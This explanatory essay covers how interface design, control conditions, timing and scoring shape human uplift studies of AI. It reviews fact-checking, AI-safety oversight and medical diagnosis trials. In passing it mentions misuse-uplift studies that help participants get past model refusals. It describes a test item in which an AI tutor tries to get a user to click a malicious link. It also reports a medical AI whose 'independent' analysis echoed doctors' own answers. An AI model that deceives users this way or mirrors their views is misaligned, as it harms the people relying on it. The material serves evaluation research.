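# How interface design, task wording and stage durations change the results of human uplift studies of AI

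## What an uplift study measures, and where design enters

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better or faster people do a task with an AI system than without it. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) lists examples from programming, legal services, customer service, academic research and biological threats. Such studies are a form of human-in-the-loop evaluation, which tests an AI system by scoring what people do while using it. A benchmark instead scores the system's own answers to a fixed set of questions, and a system can do well on a benchmark even when its users gain little.

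Uplift is the difference between people's average performance with the AI and their average performance without it. Despite the name, it can be zero or negative, which is one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for these experiments, prefers the neutral term "treatment effect". Its size depends on the AI and on the researchers' choices about who takes part, what participants see on the screen, how long they have and what the people without the AI may use instead.

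### One participant, from recruitment to score

Suppose a team wants to know whether a chatbot helps people check facts. Participants read 40 short claims and mark each one true or false. One of them, Ruth, finds the study on a website that pays people a flat fee to take part in research. Recruiting from newsrooms or universities instead would have brought in people with other habits. Recruitment can be a big job. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, reports inviting over 7,000 people, registering more than 2,000 and ending with 527 usable "red teams", people playing the attacker. The researchers also tried to spread prior experience with language models evenly across their three groups.

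A computer assigns Ruth at random to the group with the chatbot. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later gap in scores comes from the chatbot or from chance. The other group works under the control condition, the rule for what participants without the AI may use. In this study, both groups may search the web. This can give the control group some help from AI, because search engines increasingly have it built in. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests of AI models, cites Anthropic's workaround, which was to limit the control group to "2023 level online resources".

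Ruth then gets instructions, which tell her that the chatbot sometimes makes mistakes, and a five-minute tutorial. She has three minutes for each claim, split into two stages (a stage is one timed or ordered part of a session). She first gives her own answer, then sees the chatbot's verdict and may revise. Other teams would have shown the verdict at once. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) sorts 370 effect sizes from experiments on people working with AI by when the AI's help appeared. Of these, 236 came from designs that showed the AI's output while people decided, 114 from designs in which people answered first, and the rest from designs that gave the AI's help on request, after a delay or when the AI judged it necessary.

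Ruth's interface is what she sees of the AI and what she can do with it. It shows a verdict and two sentences of reasons, but no links, confidence figure or box for follow-up questions.

At the end, the team scores her revised answers and gives her 31 out of 40. It could also have timed her. In *AI and the future of work*, the UK government's AI Security Institute scored a pilot study of office tasks on quality, time, and points per minute. A score of 10 in five minutes and a score of 20 in ten give the same points per minute, which may not suit every employer.

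These choices are all defensible, but another team could defend different ones at nearly every step, and Ruth might then have scored something other than 31.

### Uplift as a function of the design

The dependence is easy to write down. Let d stand for the full list of design choices, Y for a participant's score, and E for the average over the population from which the participants come. Then

U(d) = E[Y with AI, design d] − E[Y without AI, design d]

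*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) states that "the notion of uplift is not well defined". One possible reason is that U in the formula has no value until someone specifies d. The five versions of the fact-checking study below use invented numbers for the share of claims that people judge correctly.

| Design | With the chatbot | Without it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
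| Starting design, as Ruth met it | 78% | 70% | 8 points |
| Chatbot gives its verdict without reasons | 72% | 70% | 2 points |
| Control group loses web search | 78% | 60% | 18 points |
| 45 seconds for each claim instead of three minutes | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Bonus payment for each correct answer | 81% | 73% | 8 points |

Removing the reasons lowers only the score with the chatbot, since the control group never saw them. Taking web search away from the control group lowers only that group's score, and uplift more than doubles although the chatbot has not changed. The shorter time limit lowers both scores, but it has a larger effect on the control group, who must search for themselves. The bonus raises both scores by three points and leaves the uplift unchanged, so a design choice can change behavior even when the uplift stays the same.

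A reported uplift of 18 points could come from a good chatbot or a badly equipped control group, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. The usual confidence interval does not help, because it covers only the uncertainty about U at the one d that the team ran. A prediction interval would give the range for another reasonable design. The unit matters too, because the same data from the starting design can be reported as a gain of 8 percentage points, 11 percent more correct answers, or 27 percent fewer errors.

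The formula also uses the same d for both groups, which takes work to achieve in practice. If the chatbot group gets a cleaner page with the claim laid out beside a notepad, and the control group gets a bare form, the difference in results includes the effect of the page as well as the effect of the chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control group a placeholder interface with the same layout and the AI features switched off.

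### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The same chatbot, giving the same verdicts, can be worth six points less without its reasons because its value depends on what people do with each verdict. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these behaviors from trust, which is a state of mind, and lists interface design, added friction and signs of the AI's certainty among the influences on these behaviors.

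Suppose a chatbot is right on 80 claims out of 100. In the starting design, which shows the chatbot's reasons, people accept 72 of the 80 correct verdicts and reject 8, which is under-reliance. They accept 14 of the 20 wrong verdicts, which is over-reliance, and reject 6. They therefore answer 72 + 6 = 78 claims correctly. Without the chatbot's reasons, people become more suspicious of all its verdicts. They accept 64 correct verdicts and reject 8 wrong ones, so they answer 72 claims correctly. Over-reliance falls from 14 cases to 12, but under-reliance doubles from 8 to 16. A team that measured only over-reliance would report an improvement even though people gave fewer correct answers.

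The chatbot alone would score 80. People with the chatbot score higher than people without it, so uplift is positive, but they score lower than the chatbot alone. Researchers use the term "complementarity" only when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

Measuring reliance also requires a design choice. If Ruth and the chatbot both mark a claim false, she may have followed the chatbot or she may have already known the answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that agreement rates in general do not show how advice influenced a person. If the team asks for Ruth's own answer first, it can see whether she changes it after reading the chatbot's. But this also makes her commit to an opinion before she sees the chatbot's, which people outside the laboratory may never do.

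### One condition each, or both

Ruth worked only with the chatbot and was compared with other people who worked without it, which is a between-subjects design. In a within-subjects design, each person works under both conditions, so Ruth would check 20 claims with the chatbot and 20 without. Subtracting one score from the other then largely removes the effect of her general knowledge, so the team usually needs fewer people for the same precision.

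The drawback is that working under one condition can affect how a participant performs in another. Researchers commonly respond by varying the order. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), an experiment on code comprehension, each participant reviewed two pieces of code in each of three sizes, one with AI and one without. The researchers balanced which piece came with AI across participants. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), each participant did the same physical task three times: unaided, with paper instructions and with an AI agent. All six possible orders were used across participants.

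Varying the order does not remove the problem, however, as Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*. The first round may change scores in the second, an effect called carryover. Let τ be the true effect of the AI, and let δ be the average carryover among people who began without the AI minus the average among those who began with it. The first round alone gives τ, just as a between-subjects study would. The second round gives τ + δ, so the average of the two rounds is τ + δ/2.

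Suppose that people who start with the chatbot learn from the reasons it gives to ask who published a claim, and that this habit raises their scores by 4 points when they later work alone. People who start alone carry nothing over, so δ = 0 − 4 = −4. If the true uplift is 8 points, the measured uplift is 8 in the first round and 4 in the second, and pooling the rounds gives 6. The pooled estimate is 2 points too low because what people learned from the chatbot raised their later scores without it.

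Carryover does not bias the result if it is equal on average in both groups, as it might be if everyone improved with practice. Liu and Zhang advise against using a statistical test to decide whether it is equal, because under mild conditions the test is less likely to detect a real difference in carryover than the first round alone is to detect the treatment effect. They recommend that researchers argue from the subject matter that the difference is near zero, and report how well the conclusion holds if it isn't. That argument seems hard to make in general for AI, because learning from the system is often part of using it.

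### Average uplift and highest uplift

An employer deciding whether to buy a chatbot for the whole staff needs to know the average uplift under ordinary use, when some employees will ignore it. If half the staff use the chatbot and gain 16 points, and the other half never open it and gain nothing, the employer should plan with the 8-point effect of offering it, not the 16-point effect of using it.

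Someone who worries that a chatbot could help criminals break into a hospital's network needs to know the highest uplift a capable user could reach, rather than the uplift of an average user. In the notation above, this is the largest U(d) among capable people over all the arrangements available to them. A determined attacker picks the best available model, practices, rephrases a request when the model refuses it, and keeps trying for weeks.

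A single design rarely measures both ordinary use and the highest uplift. A study of ordinary use needs a broad sample, a short tutorial, the product as sold and the time that people would normally spend. A study of the highest uplift needs skilled or well-trained users, long sessions, strong rewards for success and help with getting past refusals. The average result from a highest-uplift study would give an employer too high an estimate of the chatbot's benefit, and a small effect in an ordinary-use study would be poor evidence that a capable attacker gains little.

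An analyst also cannot recover the highest individual uplift from an ordinary study afterwards. Suppose 90 people out of 100 gain nothing from the AI and 10 gain 40 points, so the average gain is 4 points. In a between-subjects study, nobody knows what any one person would have scored in the other group, so the analyst cannot identify the ten who gained. The top scorers with the AI will include people who would have scored well without it.

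The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes an appendix to the EU's AI Code of Practice that requires signatories to use elicitation methods (ways of drawing out a model's full performance) that match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. For studies with human participants, this would probably mean two designs. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed makes a similar distinction between how well people use AI now and how well they might use it after a few more years of practice.

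### Three kinds of validity

A study has construct validity if its measures and conditions correspond to what the researchers mean to study. The fact-checking team means to study fact-checking, and much of that work is noticing which sentences in a long article are worth checking. Ruth never had to do this because she received the claims one by one, so the team may have measured something narrower than fact-checking.

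Internal validity concerns whether the AI caused the difference within the study. Suppose a quarter of the control group uses a chatbot on a phone and gains the full 8 points. The control average rises from 70 to 72, and the measured uplift drops to 6. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes this risk as greater than in most drug trials because anyone can use AI at home, and adds that bonus payments give people a motive to cheat.

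External validity is whether the result carries over to other people, settings and outcomes. Ruth received a flat fee for judging claims she did not care about, and a newspaper fact-checker with a deadline and a reputation to protect may use the same chatbot quite differently. In misuse research, participants differ even more from the people of interest, because researchers cannot recruit real attackers and have to study students and professionals instead.

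A study can have excellent internal validity and still measure uplift, U(d), for only one design d. Random assignment keeps pre-existing differences between participants from biasing the comparison between groups, whichever conditions the team chose to compare.

### Who runs these studies, and who uses them

Governments, research institutes and AI companies all run uplift studies. The AI Security Institute ran its pilot on office tasks alongside the British government's new Future of Work unit, which is to prepare the country for labor market changes. To measure average uplift, the institute recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and chose activities that occur in many occupations and need no specialist knowledge.

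The same institute commissioned RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, to study hacking. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to AI and compared uplift between skill tiers, because the institute wanted to know which kinds of attacker AI helps. They make recommendations to AI developers, corporate security teams and regulators, and urge regulators to make developers report on the uplift their models provide.

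Developers use such studies to judge whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its 2026 framework for managing severe risks, says the company supported an extensive trial in a biology laboratory because quick tests of a model's knowledge could no longer settle how dangerous the model was. The company adds that these studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

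## Ten versions of one fact-checking assistant

Ruth's study is imaginary, but researchers at Google DeepMind ran a real one much like it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) kept the task and the AI the same but varied what people saw of the AI's work, from bare search results to a full write-up with a verdict. One version raised accuracy by six percentage points, while most made no clear difference. When the researchers later tested raters from the same pool again, the best version no longer helped and the fullest one lowered accuracy.

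### The task and the assistant

The raters judged the accuracy of individual sentences, 1,918 in all, from answers that Google's chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why lakes turn green, says that certain nutrients fertilize algae. Three specially trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence, and the team treated the majority label as the truth.

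The assistant was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model that the team had trained to fact-check sentences. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The team ran it 50 times per sentence, threw out runs with formatting errors, and took the most common verdict as the AI's answer. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. For example, if 33 runs remain and 22 of them call the sentence accurate, the answer is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.67. This confidence tracked the AI's actual accuracy fairly well.

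To get a baseline, the team had 475 people from Prolific rate the sentences without the assistant, though they could search online. They had passed a general competence filter, but the team did not select them for skill at fact-checking. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and the AI was right 87.7% of the time. A majority vote among the raters, with 5.5 ratings per sentence on average, reached 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI.)

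### Routing by confidence

A meta-analysis of human-AI teams had found that people add less when the AI is stronger than they are. Jain and colleagues therefore looked for sentences on which the AI was weaker. Their method, routing by confidence, accepts the AI's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and uses the human majority vote otherwise. At a threshold of 0.62, people decided 280 sentences, about 15% of the set. The AI scored 60.5% on those sentences, while people scored 71.3%.

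Routing raised accuracy on the whole set by 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%, because it raised accuracy by 10.8 points on 15% of the sentences. The overall gain is statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the team chose the threshold using the same sentences it then used to measure accuracy, which probably inflates the result a little. A range of other thresholds below 0.74 also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

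Routing also changes what a test of the assistant measures. The AI is wrong about one time in eight on the full set but four times in ten on the 280 hard sentences, so any feature that makes people follow the AI more closely will look much worse on the hard sentences.

### What raters saw and how they scored

For the main experiment, the team divided a pool of raters into ten groups, and about 72 people took part in each. One group worked unassisted. The other nine each saw a version of the AI's output in a blue box above the sentence, with warnings that it could be misleading. No version required raters to answer before seeing the output. The team included a new unassisted group among the ten because raters might have changed since the baseline.

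The most basic version showed only the AI's search queries and results. Another added the quotations the AI had selected, which the researchers call evidence. Six more showed combinations of the evidence and reasoning, the verdict and the confidence figure. The last showed raters a debate between two full write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. "Higher" and "lower" mean a statistically significant difference from the unassisted group.

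| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Two further versions without a verdict | no clear change | higher | no clear change |
| Verdict only | no clear change | higher | no clear change |
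| Verdict and confidence | no clear change | higher | lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | lower (about 45%) |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | no clear change | 84% | lower |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other numbers in its row. Raters were right on 86% of the sentences that the AI got right and on 69.8% overall, so they must have been right on about 45% of the sentences it got wrong. Without assistance, people got 61.5% of those sentences right. The write-up with a verdict therefore helped raters a lot when the AI was right and hurt them a lot when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly canceled out. The average gain of 2.5 points, which could easily be chance, doesn't show how strongly the write-up affected people's answers.

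Search results alone also changed the average very little, but apparently for a different reason. Raters who saw them did about as well as the unassisted group whether the AI was right or wrong, so they may have ignored the material. The same was true of raters who saw the debate, which had twice as much text as the next longest version. The researchers note that they never trained the model to argue both sides, so this result is weak evidence against debate in general.

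The Evidence version was the only one that helped when the AI was right, did no harm when it was wrong, and raised the overall average. The researchers suggest that the AI's searches and quotations can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them.

The six-point gain from showing evidence has a p-value of 0.023, which would not pass a strict correction for the experiment's nine comparisons with the unassisted group, where the threshold is about 0.006. Showing evidence also clearly beat only two of the other versions, the debate and the verdict with confidence. It probably helped these raters, but the data don't establish that it is the best design. A chart caption gives the baseline as 69.3%, but the table gives 67.3%, which fits the two accuracies beside it.

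The team offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly wage if at least 80% of their answers were right. Among those raters, accuracy was 68.9% without assistance and 72.4% with evidence. The gain was 3.5 points instead of 6, and was no longer statistically significant. The difference in gains could be noise, since the bonus did not clearly change overall accuracy in either group. Every version of the assistant also slowed people down, so counting correct answers per hour might have shown a loss.

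### The benefit disappears with practice

The ten groups were too small for majority votes, so the team ran the evidence version again with 264 people and opened it to everyone who had taken part before. The majority vote now reached 84.5% accuracy on the 280 sentences. When these votes replaced the unassisted ones in the routing scheme, accuracy on the whole set rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. This gain is the paper's main result and counts as complementarity.

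The comparison is not quite fair because the 91.3% comes from people who often had practice at the task, while the 89.3% comes from the first, less practiced raters. Practice, rather than the evidence, could explain part of the two-point difference.

Results from a later wave of experiments support this worry. The team launched four versions at the same time, averaging 471 people each, and recruited from the same pool as before. Unassisted raters' accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 hard sentences. Showing evidence no longer made a detectable difference. The full write-up with verdict and confidence lowered accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

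Routing gave 90.3% with unassisted raters from this wave and 90.5% with raters who saw evidence. Evidence added 0.2 points when both groups came from the practiced pool, down from 2 points.

The two experiments used the same AI and the same sentences, but the team would have drawn different conclusions from either one alone. It would have concluded from the ten-group experiment that evidence adds six points and that the full write-up is harmless on average. It would have concluded from the later wave that evidence doesn't help and that the full write-up makes people perform worse.

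Practice may not explain all of the change. The pool of raters was not fixed, and weaker raters may have dropped out. Some raters had worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks, and some had used the assistant before and may have learned from it, which is the carryover problem again. Even so, an employer whose staff check facts every day would want the estimate from experienced raters, but most studies recruit beginners for a single session.

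### Other tasks, other results

All of this concerns one task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing and two forms of assistance on nine sets of questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the AI. Routing barely helped. Across the eight sets used to test it, the AI alone scored 68.9%, the human majority vote 49.9%, and the best combination 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items those were. On tasks about detecting deception, that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

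The researchers tested the assistance on the items where the AI was least confident. In top-2 assistance, people see the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In subtask delegation, the AI breaks the question into smaller ones, answers those it is confident about and asks the person to answer the rest. It then combines all the answers into a final one. The table shows how many of the 122 test items a majority vote got right.

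| Task | Items | People alone | Top-2 | Delegation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need web searches | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Questions about long stories | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Very hard expert questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

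The samples are tiny. The 18-point gain that Xu and colleagues report for delegation on the very hard questions amounts to two items. Still, the deception result is hard to put down to bad luck. The detailed results show that delegation produced wrong answers on all 17 items, including the nine that people working alone had got right, although the main text describes this as a gain of zero percentage points.

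This happened because of how the AI divided up the work. In the deception tasks, people read a transcript and say whether the AI assistant in it is behaving suspiciously. One transcript shows an AI tutor trying to get a user to click a malicious link in the middle of a chat about gardening. GPT-5-mini split this task into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. None of the questions was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the people helping had no chance to report it.

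Delegation suits questions made up of separate lookups, such as finding a politician who took office in the year of some other event. On the long stories, the delegation version passed only 0.5% of the subtasks to people and scored the same as the AI alone, so its "uplift" is close to a measurement of the AI by itself.

The top-2 benefit was larger for individual accuracy than for the majority vote. Individual accuracy rose almost ten points, from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the majority vote gained only four items, or about three points. On the web-search questions, individual accuracy rose from 31.7% to 36.7%, but the majority vote fell from nine correct items to six. A likely reason is that people working alone make different mistakes, which a vote can cancel, whereas people who see the same wrong suggestion tend to make the same mistake.

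Xu and colleagues describe the top-2 results as over-reliance. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the AI got right but by only 5.3 points on items it got wrong, and the smaller rise could be chance. Jain and colleagues used a stricter test, under which assistance causes over-reliance only if people do worse than they would have unaided. Top-2 assistance would not count as causing over-reliance under that test. When the AI was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, but these were hard questions that most people also got wrong without help.

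### When the answer box creates the effect

A larger follow-up found that assistance can also lead people to wrong answers on items that they would have got right but the AI would not. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items. To discourage blind agreement, they redesigned the suggestions so that raters saw up to three candidate answers in random order, without the AI's confidence. Overall accuracy hardly changed with assistance, from 62.5% to 61.7%. It rose by more than 30 points on bias and fairness questions but fell by 26.3 points on web-search questions, where the assistant could not search. On items that the AI got wrong when working alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

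The researchers recruited the groups in separate rounds and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so the differences may partly reflect who took part. They also report catching two of their own mistakes before publishing. In one, the unassisted condition had about seven ratings per web-search question and the assisted conditions had about three. A vote among seven people is usually more accurate than a vote among three, so assistance looked harmful when it wasn't.

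The other mistake came from the answer box. Questions about world cultures asked for four true-or-false judgments, and the scoring program accepted only one way of typing them. The unassisted interface let people type freely, and the program silently dropped 25.8% of their answers. The delegation interface limited what people could enter, so the program dropped only 0.08% of answers there. This difference produced most of delegation's apparent advantage on these questions.

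### Discrimination and the threshold for objecting

In one task, Shi and colleagues asked people whether an AI agent's plan was safe. With suggestions from the AI, people's accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2%, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. The suggestions may have made people less willing to call a plan unsafe, without improving their ability to tell safe plans from unsafe ones.

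Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. Suppose the task is to find errors. The hit rate H is the share of errors that a person flags, and the false alarm rate F is the share of correct items that the person flags by mistake. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The idea is that each item looks wrong to a person to some degree, and that errors look more wrong on average than correct items. The distance between the average for errors and the average for correct items is d′, which measures discrimination. The person flags everything that looks more wrong than some threshold, and the criterion, c, is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A person with a higher c needs more convincing before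 objecting.

A person with d′ = 2 and c = 0 flags 84% of errors and 16% of correct items, so she is right 84% of the time however common errors are. If a new interface makes her more reluctant to object and c rises to 0.5, she flags 69% of errors and leaves 93% of correct items unflagged. Her accuracy is then 81% when half the items are errors, and 91% when one item in ten is an error.

The same change in the same person therefore lowers her accuracy by three points in one study and raises it by seven in another, though she is no better at telling errors from correct items. In a set of 1,000 items with 100 errors, she now catches 69 errors instead of 84 and raises about 60 false alarms instead of 143. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious a missed error is. Someone who never flagged anything would be 90% accurate on this set, so accuracy is a poor measure of oversight when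 errors are rare.

The same method works on the fact-checking results if we count a wrong verdict by the AI as an "error" and a rater's opposite answer as "flagging" it. Unassisted raters never saw the verdict, but their answers could still contradict it. The calculation below is rough because it uses averages over many people.

| What raters saw | Disagreed when the AI was wrong | Disagreed when the AI was right | d′ | c |
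|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 61.5% | 28.7% | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Search results and evidence | 64.0% | 20.7% | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | about 45% | 14% | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Showing evidence mostly improved discrimination. Adding the reasoning and the verdict mostly raised the threshold for disagreeing with the AI, and left discrimination close to its unaided level.

The choice of sentences can change which version does better. On the 280 hard sentences, people scored 3.5 points higher with evidence than with the full write-up. If they behaved the same way on a set where the AI was wrong only one time in ten, they would score about 78% with evidence and 82% with the write-up. The two versions would tie if the AI were wrong about 26% of the time. People would probably behave somewhat differently on easier sentences, but Jain and colleagues found that some other versions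 outperformed evidence where the AI was more confident.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured the threshold directly. They randomly assigned people to one of five interfaces for a word puzzle, with 290 usable participants. Each person saw 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present among them. One group had no AI, three saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without extra material, and one could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the five groups.

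All three groups that saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their threshold, c, was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than in the group without AI. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation had a threshold close to that of the group without AI, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation. In two of the recommendation groups, the threshold was also lower in the ten test puzzles than in the ten practice puzzles.

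People who knew more about this kind of puzzle discriminated better, but their knowledge had no detectable effect on their threshold. Benk and Miller conclude from this that expertise gives no protection. That seems too strong for a study of laypeople who solved 20 puzzles each, and whether it holds for professionals such as doctors is still unknown.

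## Doctors and patients using medical chatbots

Two trials, a year apart, tested doctors with and without GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, using the same written cases and scoring method. In the first trial, doctors with the AI scored about 2 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second, they scored 7 to 10 points higher. The second team attributes its result to the interface it built, but the interface was only one of several things that changed between the trials.

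### An ordinary chatbot

For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 doctors at the end of 2023, about half of them still in training. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients, using the patient's history, examination findings and laboratory results. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers from its training data.

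Half the doctors could use ChatGPT alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference service UpToDate. The other half had only the usual resources. The researchers did not train the first group to use the chatbot or require them to use it, but every surviving chat log shows that these doctors did use it.

Doctors' median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%, well above the doctors who had access to it.

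Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting may explain this. They had refined their own prompt over several attempts and gave GPT-4 the whole case together with the questions, while the doctors had to decide for themselves what to type. Doctors may also have stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, points out that the trial did not test any of these explanations. The size of the gap is also uncertain. GPT-4 answered each of the six cases three times, and its lead over the unassisted doctors was 16 points, with an interval from 2 to 30.

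The scoring also affected the result. Each case is worth 19 points, with 12 for listing evidence for and against three possible diagnoses and only two for the final diagnosis. The team chose this system to measure reasoning as well as the answer, which is a sensible aim, but a doctor can identify the disease and still get a mediocre score. When Goh and colleagues looked only at whether the final diagnosis was at least partly right, the odds were 1.9 times as high with the chatbot (interval 0.9 to 4.0). If 70% of diagnoses were right without the chatbot, for example, about 82% would be right with it. A paper that led with this result would have sounded much more hopeful, although the result is also compatible with no effect.

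### A purpose-built interface

Several of the same researchers then built a version of GPT-4 for working with doctors, described in *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). They used a long set of standing instructions, rather than retraining, to make the model analyze the case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticize each diagnosis. The doctor could then discuss the case with it.

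The team randomly assigned sessions of up to five doctors to one of two orders. In the AI-first group, doctors pasted the case into the system and read its analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, doctors answered using their usual resources, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then kept or revised their answers.

| | Standard chatbot | Purpose-built interface |
|---|---|---|
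| Doctors | 50 | 70 |
| Dates | November to December 2023 | December 2024 to January 2025 |
| Cases and time | Up to six in an hour | The same |
| Preparation | None | Live demonstration, with help available |
| Use of the AI | Optional | Required |
| Doctors who used such AI weekly or more | 16% | 39% |
| Score without AI | 74% | 75% |
| Score with AI | 76% | 85% AI-first, 82% AI-second |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% |

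The scores are medians in the first trial and averages in the second. The second paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median of 89.5%, rounded and listed alongside the doctors' averages. On either figure, doctors came much closer to the AI's score than they had the year before.

Everett and colleagues argue that the gains came from tailoring the AI for collaboration, since neither the AI's score alone nor the doctors' unaided score had risen. That does make a stronger model or weaker doctors an unlikely explanation. It doesn't rule out the demonstration, the requirement to use the AI or the doctors' greater experience with chatbots. (The paper exaggerates the difference in experience a little. It says that 32% of doctors in the earlier trial were first-time users, while the earlier trial's own table says that 16% had never used the chatbot.)

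Pasting in the case may have mattered most because it guaranteed that the AI received every detail, as it did when Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4 alone. A standard chatbot with the instruction "paste in the whole case first" might have achieved much of the same gain. The AI-first group scored highest even though the synthesis of the two opinions, the most distinctive part of the new interface, was optional in that group.

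The interface also presented its analysis in almost the same format as the answer sheet, with ranked diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and next steps, so doctors could earn points by copying it. But they did more than fill in the form, because the AI-second group's score on the final diagnosis and next steps alone rose by 15 points after they saw the AI's analysis.

A fair test of the interface would randomly assign doctors to the standard chatbot or the custom one and give both groups the same demonstration and instructions. Without such a test, chance could also explain part of the difference between the two trials. In the second trial, the gain was 6.8 points for the AI-second group (interval 4.0 to 9.6) and 9.9 points for the AI-first group (4.7 to 15). These gains exceed the first trial's 2-point gain by 4.8 points (interval roughly −2 to 11) and 7.9 points (roughly 0 to 16).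 The true difference between the trials may therefore be smaller than their headline results suggest.

### A control group that knew help was coming

The second trial had no separate group of doctors working without AI. Its 75% figure comes from the answers the AI-second group gave before using AI, which causes two problems.

The AI-second group's gain is the difference between each doctor's first and second attempts at a case. Some people improve an answer by looking at it again, and the trial can't separate that from the effect of the AI. The AI-first group is compared with the AI-second group's first attempts. Those doctors knew they would soon get help and could revise, so they may have put in less effort, which would exaggerate the AI's benefit. Their first attempts scored 75%, close to the 74% in the earlier trial, which suggests that their effort did not drop much, although different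 people graded the two trials.

The order made little difference to the total score. AI-first scored 3.0 points higher (interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a gap of about 10 points. AI-first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, though this was one of several secondary comparisons.

The order also affected the AI's analysis, even though Everett and colleagues had told the AI to analyze each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of 29 cases from the AI-second group, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 14 times. In 29 matched cases from the AI-first group, where the AI had not seen any doctor's answers, this happened only once. The AI was probably adapting its "independent" opinion to what the doctor had written. A doctor who sees such an opinion may take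 agreement as confirmation, even though the opinion is partly based on the doctor's own answers.

Asking doctors to answer first, which researchers often recommend to guard against over-reliance, can weaken the advice they get. A system could avoid this by producing its analysis before it receives the doctor's answers and hiding that analysis until the doctor has finished.

The questions matter as well as the interface. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, describes another trial in which 92 doctors answered questions about managing patients. Access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2), and doctors spent about two minutes longer on each case. The gain is close to that of the AI-second group, though the task was different. Some of it may come from the extra time, since doctors might also do better with two more minutes per case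 and no AI.

### Scans, heart traces and endoscopy

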